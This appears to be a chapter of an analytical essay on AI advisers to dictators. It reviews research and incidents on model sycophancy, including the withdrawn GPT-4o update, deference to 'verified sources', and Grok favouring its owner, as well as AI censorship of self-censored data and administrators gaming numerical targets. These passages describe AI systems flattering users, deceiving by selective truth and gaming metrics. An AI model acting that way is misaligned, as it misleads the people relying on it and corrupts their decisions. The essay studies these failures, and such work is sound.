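In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days. Users had posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and encouraging people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

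Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the formal tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests that could stop a release checked for sycophancy. The episode supports the account of feedback training given above, although the evidence is the company's own diagnosis and not a controlled experiment.

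The error came to light because millions of people were using the model, many of them disliked being flattered, and they could complain in public. A ruler's private AI adviser would have very few users, and the one whose opinion counted might be satisfied with a flatterer.

### An estimate of a war

A simple example shows what a flattered ruler could still learn. Suppose that an AI adviser would put the chance of winning a war at 30 per cent if nobody had told it what to think. The ruler has said that he believes it is 80. The adviser gives his opinion a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and its own estimate the rest, so it reports

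*(1 − w) × 30 + w × 80 = 30 + 50w*

If *w* is 0.4, it reports 50. A ruler who takes this at face value believes that a neutral machine has rated the war an even fight.

A ruler who knows that *w* is 0.4 can work backwards. His own opinion contributed 0.4 × 80, or 32 points. Subtracting this from 50 leaves 18, and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.6 gives 30. Flattery therefore loses him no information if he knows how much of it there is.

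But he probably won't know the amount. If *w* could be anything from 0 to 0.6, a report of 50 might come from an honest adviser whose estimate is 50, from one whose estimate is 5 and who gives the ruler's opinion a weight of 0.6, or from an adviser with any estimate in between. The ruler is in the same position as when a harvest figure reached him through five officials who each added an unknown percentage. He can still tell that the true estimate is no higher than 50, because flattery can only have pulled the report up toward his own 80.

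Real models don't apply a fixed weight. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions that invited them to endorse a claim they should have challenged, and the share of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent for the best model to 47.88 per cent for the worst. The average was 14 per cent when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34 per cent when he did not. A ruler who has already announced his victory belongs with the second group. (Developers have since released newer versions of these models, so the figures are a better guide to the spread than to present levels.)

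### What flattery does to the listener

In the war example, the adviser flatters by slightly distorting a number. An adviser could also flatter by choosing which true facts to report. If the enemy has twice as many tanks but they are old, the adviser could mention only their age and mislead without saying anything false.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested how such selection affects people. They showed 557 participants the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. Every group was supposed to see only sequences that fitted the true rule,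 but the groups differed in how the chatbot picked them.

When the sequences came from a random list, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule. With the chatbot's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9 per cent did, close to the 8.4 per cent who found it when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "increase by two" would see 8, 10 and 12 and feel that he was making progress. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot. Most people given the random list also failed to find the rule, but they knew they had failed, and confidence in that group fell by 57 points.

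The study used an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, whereas a ruler has other sources and stronger opinions. More people also dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the study matters for rulers because it shows that an adviser can make a person surer of a mistake without telling him anything false.

The participants may have been careless, and a shrewd ruler might see through the flattery. To test this, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly. The user starts out undecided between a true and a false belief. In each of 100 rounds, he states an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a three-in-five chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot passes on one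 of them at random. A flattering chatbot passes on whatever best supports the opinion he just stated, and makes something up if necessary.

The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered him, because the flattery tended to reinforce whichever opinion he voiced first. Even a chatbot that flattered him in one round out of ten made the error significantly more common.

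Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. They prevented the chatbot from inventing evidence, and they told the user that it might be flattering him, but not how often, which put him in the position of the ruler who doesn't know *w*. Each remedy helped, but even together they didn't eliminate the problem. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled a suspicious user more than one that could invent evidence, probably because careful selection is harder to notice than invention. When the chatbot could invent evidence, very frequent flattery misled him less often than occasional flattery, because he soon noticed it and stopped listening, though he then learned little about the truth either. A chatbot that could state only true things misled him more often the more it flattered him.

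The exact rates in these simulations depend on numbers the researchers chose. The simulations show that an intelligent, suspicious leader can in principle still be misled, but they can't show how often this would happen to a real leader.

### A flattered leader and the decision to fight

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, expect AI to enter decisions about going to war in two ways. A government might let an automated defence system respond to an attack by itself, or leaders might use AI predictions and recommendations while making the final decision themselves. AI already contributes indirectly by helping to collect and analyse intelligence. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed to open their models to American defence work, so language models are no longer far from such decisions. These examples come from a democracy, but there is no obvious reason why a dictator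 would be slower to use the technology.

Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will defer too readily to a machine's advice. People tend to trust computer-generated answers, a habit known as automation bias, and a model that writes like a thoughtful colleague may strengthen it. A leader could treat a statistical output as a considered judgement, and could also use it to avoid feeling responsible for a war.

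A ruler who defers to a flattering AI adviser makes the mistake of counting his own opinion twice, once directly and once as part of the adviser's. Suppose that he will attack only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 60 per cent, and that he gives his own estimate and the adviser's equal weight. His own estimate is 80 per cent. If an honest adviser tells him 30 per cent, the average is 55 and he does not attack. If a flattering adviser tells him 50 per cent instead, the average is 65 and he attacks.

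Complete deference would save the ruler in this case, because he would accept the adviser's report of 50 and not attack. With stronger flattery, it would not. If *w* were 0.8, the adviser would report 70 and the ruler would go to war, believing he was deferring to the adviser when its report mostly reflected his own view.

The estimate would also affect the people around him. A general who privately thinks the chance is 30 per cent already has to contradict the ruler to say so. He would now also have to contradict a system that has read every intelligence file, and an official record that puts the chance at 50 per cent. No experiment has established how much this would discourage him from speaking up, but it can hardly make it easier.

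### Measuring flattery and training it away

Sycophancy in AI models doesn't have to be permanent. Developers can test for it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates from under 1 per cent to nearly half, which makes it hard to argue that useful models must flatter. Some Claude models scored close to zero on their test.

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the training step that makes models more sycophantic. When a user's belief is false, the developers subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with it. In the earlier example, raters preferred agreement 60 per cent of the time, which gave the agreeing answer an advantage of about 0.4. A penalty of the same size cancels that advantage, so the model agrees with the ruler 20 per cent of the time, as it did before this training. This is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy. To get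 below 20 per cent, developers would need a larger penalty.

The correction depends on knowing which beliefs are false. This is easy for a wrong answer in arithmetic, but somebody on the training team has to list the ruler's belief that he will win a war as an error, and that person may well be one of the frightened engineers discussed earlier. He can leave it off the list without conspiring with anyone, telling himself, correctly, that nobody knows how a war will end.

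A model that has learned not to flatter the ruler may still accept what his officials tell it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" gave a certain wrong answer. In seven models, the note overturned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they got right without it. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unaffected. In most of the models, the note overturned more correct answers than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

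Kumar and Chopra then looked inside several open models for the patterns of activity that went with each kind of pressure. In three model families, cancelling the pattern for sources reduced agreement with a wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while cancelling the pattern for users had a much smaller effect. The tendency to agree with sources is therefore at least partly separate from the tendency to agree with users, and reducing one may not reduce the other.

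For a ruler, this would bring back the old problem through the reports his adviser relies on. The adviser might tell him frankly that his plan is bad, but still accept a defence ministry report, stamped as verified, that 95 per cent of his tanks are ready to fight. Believing a verified source is usually sensible, and a real adviser would have more than one document to consult. But if every ministry has reason to exaggerate, the other documents may well agree with the first.

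### Asking without saying who is asking

A ruler can ask a model a question without revealing his name or his opinion, whereas he can't consult his defence minister anonymously. The evidence suggests that withholding both would help. Wang and colleagues found that models gave way much less to an opinion introduced with "they believe" than to one introduced with "I believe". Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before the question, and wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users in this test were invented, so it measures how sensitive the models are to user profiles, not how often they flatter real people.

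The ruler could use anonymity to measure the flattery. He tells one fresh copy of his adviser that the person asking expects an 80 per cent chance of victory, and tells another that the person expects 20. In the earlier example, with *w* at 0.4, the first copy reports 50 and the second reports 26. The reports differ by 24 points and the stated opinions by 60, so the ruler can calculate that *w* is 24 divided by 60, or 0.4, and recover the adviser's own estimate of 30. This wouldn't work on a minister, because he would know who was asking both times.

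In practice, the ruler would find it hard to hide his identity. Very few people could ask whether to invade a country and attach the army's deployment plans, so the question itself would suggest who was asking. A secure system would also have to verify his identity before showing him those plans. If the model's data included his speeches, it could infer the official view without a user profile. He could have a clerk ask the question with everything that pointed to him removed, but that would take out some of the detail that makes advice useful. He would also have to keep his opinion to himself, which rulers surrounded by yes-men seldom do.

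### When the ruler's people are the raters

Anonymity protects the ruler only from flattery that depends on who is asking. If his appointees rate the adviser's answers during training and mark down every answer that doubts his victory, the model learns to be optimistic about the war. It reports 50 to the ruler, his clerk and a student in the provinces. The test with two copies then gives the same figure both times, and the ruler concludes that his adviser doesn't flatter him and that 50 is its honest estimate.

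Loyal appointees could also distort the model much faster than ordinary raters do. In the earlier example, a 60 per cent preference for agreement and a *β* of 1 raised agreement from 20 to 27 per cent. If the appointees chose the agreeing answer 99 times out of 100, the same amount of training would raise agreement to 96 per cent. Suspecting that somebody kept a record of their ratings would be enough to make them choose this way, even if they did not believe in the war.

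The ruler might rate the adviser himself, perhaps by approving or rejecting its daily briefings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also judge the answers, because a person who holds a mistaken belief will prefer answers that agree with it. If they are right, a ruler who rated answers to his own questions would be an extreme case, since no other rater would balance his errors.

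The nearest real case of a system that flatters the man who controls it is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025 users of X, which Musk also owns, found that Grok would rank Musk above almost anyone at almost anything. It rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and placed his mind among the greatest in history. Musk blamed users for manipulating it with leading questions, and many of the replies disappeared. Grok was praising Musk to members of the public, so a ruler with such a system would get the same praise even if he hid his identity.

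Nobody outside xAI knows whether the praise came from the training, the system's standing instructions or the users' wording, so the case is weak evidence that raters had taught Grok to admire its owner. Two earlier incidents are better evidence that a system can favor its owner without an order from him. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's instructions included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, which a senior engineer at the company said an employee had added without approval, thinking it would help. In July 2025 users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed subjects such as the war in Gaza. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the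 instructions after these reports.

Musk's critics could question Grok in public and publish its answers within minutes. In a dictatorship, the appointees who had trained the model would be best placed to notice the same fault, but to report it they would have to tell the ruler that the model's praise of him was exaggerated.

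## Citizens who hide their views, and AI trained on what they say

An AI administrator that never flattered the ruler would still have to find out what his citizens thought, and they have as much reason as his officials to watch what they say. In August 1968 Nicolae Ceausescu denounced the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia in Bucharest's Palace Square, and tens of thousands of Romanians cheered him. In December 1989 he spoke there again, to a crowd that party officials had assembled, but this time the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the 1989 speech and points out the shock recorded on video.

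### Why a regime can look popular until it falls

The Romanians had been doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means misrepresenting in public what one privately wants or believes because of social or political pressure. He explained in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), and in earlier work on the revolutions of 1989, how this can make a hated government look secure until just before it collapses.

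In Kuran's explanation, most people who dislike a government will not protest alone, but will join once enough others are protesting. The share needed, or threshold, differs from person to person. In one of his examples, ten people have thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person with a threshold of zero protests whatever the others do, but one protester is only 10 per cent of the group, so nobody else joins.

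Now suppose an official insults one of the two people with a threshold of 20, and his threshold falls to 10. He joins the lone protester, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the next person. That makes 30 per cent, and the process continues until nine of the ten are protesting. In both cases, an observer on the day before would have seen one protester and nine people going about their business.

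The participants in a revolution may be as surprised as the ruler. Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76 per cent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. Public opinion is therefore harder to report than a harvest. The district official who hid the failure of a third of his crop knew about it, but an East German who knew his own opinion of the government did not know how many of his neighbours would march, and perhaps not whether he would march himself.

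Kuran's theory is difficult to test because nobody can observe a person's threshold before they act on it. As a result, the theory is consistent with any outcome, whether or not a revolution happens. Kuran accepts that it can't predict when a revolution will happen, and regards this unpredictability as a finding about revolutions.

### When repression leaves a ruler guessing

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they really think, and the more reason he has to worry about his own safety. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

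Gehlbach and his co-authors accept that fear hides discontent, but they doubt that it always makes a ruler less secure, because the police who frighten people can also stop a revolt. To see which effect wins, they built a model with a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. Both watch how the public behaves, for example at a rally. People always cheer a popular ruler. They sometimes cheer an unpopular one too, and do so more often the more repressive he is. After a cheering rally,

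*chance that he is popular = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)*

where *p* is the chance that he was popular before anyone saw the rally, and *q* is the chance that people cheer a ruler they dislike. The ruler then decides whether to call out his security forces. They protect him completely, but they are expensive, although less so in a very repressive state that already has them on the payroll. If he does not call them out, the opposition may challenge him, and a challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular.

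Suppose, for example, that *p* is 40 per cent and that the opposition thinks a challenge is worthwhile if the ruler is more than 40 per cent likely to be unpopular.

Under mild repression, people who dislike a ruler still cheer him 20 per cent of the time. When a rally cheers him, there is a 77 per cent chance that he is popular, so the opposition stays at home and he needs no troops.

Under moderate repression, people cheer a ruler they dislike 60 per cent of the time, so after the same rally, the chance that he is popular is only 53 per cent. The opposition will now challenge him unless he calls out his forces. If calling them out would reduce the value of his office to him by 60 per cent, he does better to hold them back, even though there is a 47 per cent chance that the cheers are insincere and he loses office.

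Under severe repression, people who dislike the ruler still cheer him 90 per cent of the time, so he learns almost nothing from a rally. His forces are always ready, and he calls them out every time, though doing so reduces the value of his office by perhaps 20 per cent. He knows less about his people than either of the other two rulers, but nobody can remove him.

Wintrobe's claim therefore holds best for a moderately repressive ruler, and only if he was fairly unlikely to be popular to begin with. A ruler can also be safe but ignorant, and this harms his subjects because he can keep a ruinous policy for years without learning how much they hate it.

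The opposition's beliefs matter as much as the ruler's. The moderately repressive ruler is in danger because the opposition doesn't believe the cheers. He can reduce the danger by holding an election that is rigged, but not too heavily. In the example, his best option is to rig it so that he always wins if he is popular and wins about 74 per cent of the time if he is not. A victory then makes the opposition just confident enough in his popularity to stay at home, which it would not do if he rigged the vote any further. His chance of surviving rises from 53 to 88 per cent.

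In an early version of the argument, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) claimed that the dilemma disappears if a dictator can adjust punishments finely enough to produce the amount of self-censorship he wants. In the published article, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) claim only that elections can ease it. They add that a ruler who can manipulate information in this way may find it worthwhile to repress more.

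The model leaves out AI, but an accurate AI that privately told the moderately repressive ruler whether he was popular would let him call out his forces only when he needed them. He would then never fall, whatever the opposition believed. To do this, the AI would have to distinguish sincere cheers from the feigned ones that mislead everyone else.

### Asking people without making them answer

Researchers who want to know how many people hide their views often use a list experiment. They give one random group a list of three statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 1.2 statements on average and the second with 1.9, about 70 per cent of people must agree with the sensitive one, although no individual has admitted to it.

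Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues used the method in Russia in early 2015, with lists of politicians. They estimated that about 80 per cent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 percentage points of the figure from direct questions. So a year after the annexation of Crimea, most of his popularity seems to have been real.

The results in China were very different. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found that over 90 per cent of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. They regard even the list figures as an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list either.

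The Russian team later found a serious weakness in the method. In eight new experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022, Putin's support came out much lower than in direct polls. But results from similar lists on less sensitive subjects suggested that the method itself was lowering the figures, perhaps because people count less carefully when a list is longer. The team could not rule out that Putin was still as popular as the polls indicated. The same error could explain some of the 20-to-40-point gap in China, though probably not all of it.

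A ruler could commission list experiments himself. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, notes that authoritarian governments already run opinion polls that only officials may read, because they want to know what the public thinks without letting the public know it too. A list experiment needs only a few thousand honest answers and no AI, but its respondents must believe that nobody can trace their answers back to them. That is harder to believe in a country whose government is known to record everything else.

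### An AI censor trained on censored posts

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested what happens when AI learns from people who are hiding their views. Repression leads people to censor themselves, so the data contain less useful information, and an AI system trained on them performs worse. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. According to Farrell, he scored their political sensitivity with a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company, which let him approximate the tools that Chinese censors use. An AI censor learns from examples of acceptable and forbidden posts. Yang examined how its accuracy changed with the amount of repression that preceded it.

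The AI censor's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. The decline was larger in times of crisis, when, according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, "people reveal their true preferences". This is probably because people had avoided the most dangerous subjects in normal times, so the system had seen few examples of what they would say about them. A censor that appears very accurate in normal times can therefore fail in a crisis, when the government most needs it.

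One such week followed the death of Li Wenliang in February 2020. Police had reprimanded Li, a doctor in Wuhan, for warning colleagues about the new coronavirus. When he died of it, posts about him flooded Chinese social media, and many went far beyond condolences (McGregor 2020). The authorities had to let people express some grief. They also studied the reaction, and a leaked report on web users' emotional response soon appeared abroad. But officials were also adding fake posts. According to The China Project's *More than just censorship* (2020), one district in Hangzhou claimed over 40,000 views for the posts it had invented. An AI system that later used that week's posts to learn public opinion would have learned partly from the government's fake ones.

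Collecting more of the same data barely helped in Yang's simulations. To see why, suppose that 40 per cent of citizens oppose the ruler, but only one opponent in ten says so and the rest claim to support him. A survey of 1,000 people will find about 4 per cent opposed, give or take a percentage point. A survey of 10 million will also find 4 per cent, give or take about a hundredth of a point. The larger survey removes almost all the random error but leaves the error caused by lying, and its precision could easily make the ruler more confident in a figure that is wrong by a factor of ten.

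Accuracy did improve significantly when Yang added posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which China's censors did not control. These posts gave the system examples of the kind of criticism that people in China avoided. Yang concludes that free speech in open countries can make censorship in closed ones more effective.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) reads the research as showing that foreign posts do not fully make up for the gaps in domestic data. He points out that people inside China criticise the government through puns, homophones and cultural references that may not appear in posts written abroad. This is compatible with Yang's result, since a significant improvement can still leave a censor well short of what it could do with honest data. Law, a Hong Kong activist in exile, advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that they don't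 supply examples of the coded language used at home.

Deleting posts need not hide much from the ruler. *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) cites an estimate that censors make nearly 90 per cent of their deletions on Weibo within 24 hours, but a platform can keep a copy of everything it deletes. Repression deprives the ruler of information mainly through fear, because people who censor themselves leave no posts to copy.

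Yang measured how well AI recognises posts that a censor would want to remove, not how well a ruler understands his people. The company's scores mark what is politically sensitive, not what is sincere or widely believed. A classifier that misses many critical posts could still show a ruler that farmers are angry, as long as it finds enough of them. And a perfect censor could delete every critical post without knowing how many critics had stayed silent. So the study is good evidence that fear thins out the data, but only indirect evidence of how badly a ruler would misjudge the country.

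There is also evidence that people will say a great deal online if a regime lets them. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu analysed 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013. They found millions that discussed protests and strikes or made explicit allegations of corruption, and judged social media an effective tool for watching officials. But ProMarket reports that posts about corruption had mentioned only a third of the officials who were later charged with it. That is still a lot more than a ruler would hear from the officials themselves.

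Those data end in 2013, when the government began a much harsher campaign against critical bloggers, so Chinese users may be much more careful now. Most of the allegations also concerned officials below the top leadership, whom the leaders want to watch. A ruler who tolerates complaints about mayors but punishes complaints about himself could end up with good information about every other official but not about his own mistakes, which do the most harm.

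### How a ruler's assumptions come back to him

Censored data are more worrying to a ruler because he doesn't know which way they are wrong. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that machine learning is likely to reproduce a leader's own assumptions in a form that looks like independent evidence.

This could happen without any lying. Suppose two provinces contain equally many dissidents, but the ruler suspects the north, so he sends 80 inspectors there and 20 to the south. Each inspector finds ten dissidents a year in either province, so the records show 800 in the north and 200 in the south. An AI administrator trained on these records concludes that 80 per cent of dissidents live in the north, and it recommends sending 80 per cent of the inspectors there next year. If the ruler had suspected the south instead and sent 80 inspectors there, the same system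 would have concluded that 80 per cent of dissidents live in the south.

Democracies have this problem too, and Farrell and his co-authors started from American and European worries about biased policing software. They argue that the problem would be worse in a dictatorship, where journalists, courts and opposition parties cannot expose the bias. But a statistician who compared arrests per inspector would find ten in both provinces and see the mistake. So the spiral also requires that nobody makes this comparison, or that nobody wants to tell the ruler about it. Farrell has since described the essay's boldest statements as "plausibility claims", and he presents Yang's study as the first real test of a similar argument. He has an interest in reading it that way because the study supports his essay, though Yang reached his argument independently.

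Propaganda can have a similar effect through the text that language models learn from. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with the Chinese edition of Wikipedia, which is uncensored but regularly blocked in China. They trained word embeddings on each. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The two encyclopedias produced very different associations for ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action, and the difference carried over to applications built on the embeddings.

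Baidu Baike, the censored source, is also much larger, with 27 million entries against 1.3 million for Chinese Wikipedia (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). Chinese rules widen the imbalance for models built in China by requiring training data to come from "lawful sources", which Global Voices (2025) understands to exclude text that censors have banned.

Renting a foreign model would only partly protect a ruler from his own propaganda. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that state-coordinated media can influence models that the state doesn't regulate, because developers train on text from the open internet. Fortune (2026) describes an audit of 37 countries in which the researchers put 6,051 prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English.

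A ruler who asks such a model about his country in his own language may therefore get a milder version of what his newspapers have been printing. He could also ask in English. The audit measured how favourable the descriptions were, and a model that generally describes a government favourably might still report accurately on a set of complaints. But a ruler who takes the model's answer about his country as an outsider's opinion is mistaken about its source, and may count it as independent confirmation of what his newspapers say.

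### What people's conduct gives away

People can hide their views more easily than they can change how they live. A man who praises the ruler at work may still move his savings abroad, apply for a passport and look up banned news at night. An AI system that could combine bank records, travel, phone locations and private messages might reveal views he would never share with a pollster. If so, the authoritarian data problem would be limited to public speech, and a ruler could get round it by collecting other kinds of data.

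A ruler can probably learn about material conditions from what people do. If families in one district buy half as much meat as last year and start selling their furniture, they are getting poorer, whatever they say in surveys and whatever the district official has reported. They aren't doing it to send a message, and few would keep buying meat they couldn't afford to mislead a computer. With honest sales data, a ruler could learn about a food shortage this way in days.

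Loyalty is harder to measure because, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, people learn which signals the authorities are watching and stop sending them. They leave their phones at home, change their routes or move from public posts to private chats, while the system is still set up to detect their old behaviour. Many Hong Kong protesters in 2019 bought single metro tickets with cash so that their usual travel cards would not show where they had been. Such caution is inconvenient, and leaving a phone at home every Saturday may itself look suspicious. But people also leave their phones at home for other reasons, and an observer can't easily tell who is hiding something.

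Private messages seem the most promising source, since people say things in them that they would not say in public, but they stop when they learn that somebody is reading. In September 2025, microphones at a Beijing parade caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. Law describes a user of the messaging service WeChat who then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The joke disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Anyone who heard about this learned what kind of joke not to send on WeChat. A ruler who wants to learn from private messages has to avoid interfering with them, because each time he blocks one or punishes its author, he warns other users to be careful.

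Even a complete record of what citizens do would not reveal who secretly opposes the ruler, which is what he most wants to know. To train a system to recognise secret opponents by their purchases and journeys, his engineers need examples, and the ones they have are people the police have caught. Those people may have been unusually careless, or may not have been opponents at all. The system learns to find people who resemble them, so it will classify a careful opponent as loyal if he shops and travels like his loyal neighbours.

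A deeper difficulty is that data on conduct can't show how many protesters it would take for a particular person to join them. Such data can show that people are poor or that they are leaving, and both may make a revolt more likely. But in Kuran's example of ten people, the man whose threshold fell from 20 per cent to 10 did nothing different until someone else was already in the street. The change that brought down the government took place in his head, and he may not have noticed it himself.

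A ruler may not need to know this if he can stop protests anyway. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led governments to buy more AI for public security, and those purchases reduced later unrest, as Yang explained in a 2021 talk. This is direct evidence that AI can help control what people do, and it limits how far we can generalise from the failures of AI censors. It isn't evidence that the government understood what people wanted, since a city can become quieter because its residents are content or because they know that a camera will recognise them.

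Control of this kind may even make a ruler less informed, since protests are one of the few ways frightened people tell him what they think. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's COVID-19 restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to detect. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, observes that the movement had grown despite heavy online censorship and surveillance. On 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Economic strain had also pushed it to relax them, so the protests may not have been decisive. But if better cameras had deterred everyone from protesting, the leaders would have had one less sign that people were no longer willing to tolerate the restrictions.

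### A hundred opponents in a million people

Predicting which individuals are dangerous would be hard even if nobody hid their views, because false alarms would far outnumber real opponents. In a city of a million people with 100 real opponents, a test that is 99 per cent accurate would flag 99 of them and 9,999 other people.

For half the people on the list to be opponents, the test would have to flag only about one innocent person in 10,000 while still catching nearly every opponent. The government could also run a second test on everyone flagged by the first. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 98 opponents and 100 innocent people would remain on the list. But two tests that use the same phone records will tend to be wrong about the same people, such as a nurse who travels at odd hours and keeps her phone switched off.

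Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, and that false alarms will overwhelm the security services. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. The list cuts the number of people the police need to worry about by 99 per cent and misses one opponent. At two hours a case, ten officers could review all 10,098 names in a year. A ruler who arrested everyone on the list would make thousands of enemies, as Anastasopoulos and Lian warn, but one who only watched them might find the list very useful. That would depend on what the officers could learn in two hours about people who were hiding their views.

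The ruler may also want to know how many opponents he has, even if he can't tell who they are. He can estimate this with a flawed test if he knows its error rates precisely. He expects about 10,000 false alarms in a million people, so he subtracts them from the 10,098 people flagged and concludes that there are about 100 opponents. But a small mistake about the rate of false alarms makes his estimate badly wrong. If the true rate is 1.1 per cent and he thinks it is 1, the test flags 11,098 people and he concludes that there are about 1,100 opponents, eleven times the real number.

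Widespread discontent would be much easier to count. If 300,000 of the million were discontented, the same mistake about false alarms would give the ruler an estimate of about 301,000. The rare-event problem therefore makes it difficult to find conspirators, but it matters little for the danger Kuran described, in which most of the population has turned against the ruler and each person thinks he is nearly alone.

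In that case, preference falsification causes the error instead. If the 300,000 discontented people hide their views so well that the test catches only one in ten, it flags 30,000 of them and, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, 7,000 others. A ruler who still believes that the test catches 99 per cent of discontented people would calculate that there are about 28,000, less than a tenth of the real number. To correct the figure, he would have to know what share of discontented people the test misses, which he could measure only on people whose real views he already knew.

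### What better models could change

Some of these weaknesses are specific to particular systems and may not last. A classifier trained only on Weibo posts could not recognise a criticism that nobody had made on Weibo. A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of text from freer countries and can often work out a new pun from its context, so it has part of the advantage Yang gained by adding Twitter posts. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, documents the use of such models for censorship and surveillance in China. Law reports that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, but the number of such cases could well fall. Better models could also reduce false alarms, combine more kinds of records and show the ruler how uncertain their estimates are.

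AI models trained on what citizens say could not recover an opinion that a citizen had never expressed in any form. Nor could they measure the resulting error without a sample of people who answer honestly. A clever model might estimate it from citizens who had moved abroad, or from what people said in the last crisis, but emigrants differ from those who stay, and people's views change after a crisis. It is unclear how large the remaining error would be. It probably differs a great deal between a country like Russia in 2015, where most people seem to have meant what they told pollsters, and one where nearly half of them might be lying.

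More powerful surveillance could also make the data worse. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where any inmate might be watched at any moment. Governments exaggerate what their AI can detect, and people who believe them censor themselves even when nobody is watching. The ruler gets more obedience than his cameras could produce on their own, but the records his AI administrator analyzes then come from people who behave as if they are being watched.

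A ruler who wanted an honest sample of public opinion could announce that for one year nobody in a certain city would be punished for anything they said. But the residents might not believe him, just as officials might not believe a promise of safety. If the residents did believe him, everyone in the city would learn how unpopular he was at the same time as he did, including people who had been waiting to oppose him until enough others would join them.

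## When AI governs by measured targets

A ruler who governs through AI administrators has to tell them what to achieve, and often the only practical way is to set them a numerical target. He can ask for a larger harvest, cleaner air or fewer poor households, and reward whichever administrator reports the best figure. The figure can mislead him even if nobody is afraid of him, because it may be easier to improve the figure than to improve what it measures.

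Gaming a target is a different problem from sycophancy. A sycophantic adviser shifts its answer toward what the ruler believes, so he can detect it by telling two copies that he believes different things and comparing their replies. That test doesn't detect an administrator that games the harvest figure, because it responds only to how the ruler calculates its score and reports the same inflated number whether he expects a good harvest or a bad one.

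### What Goodhart's law covers

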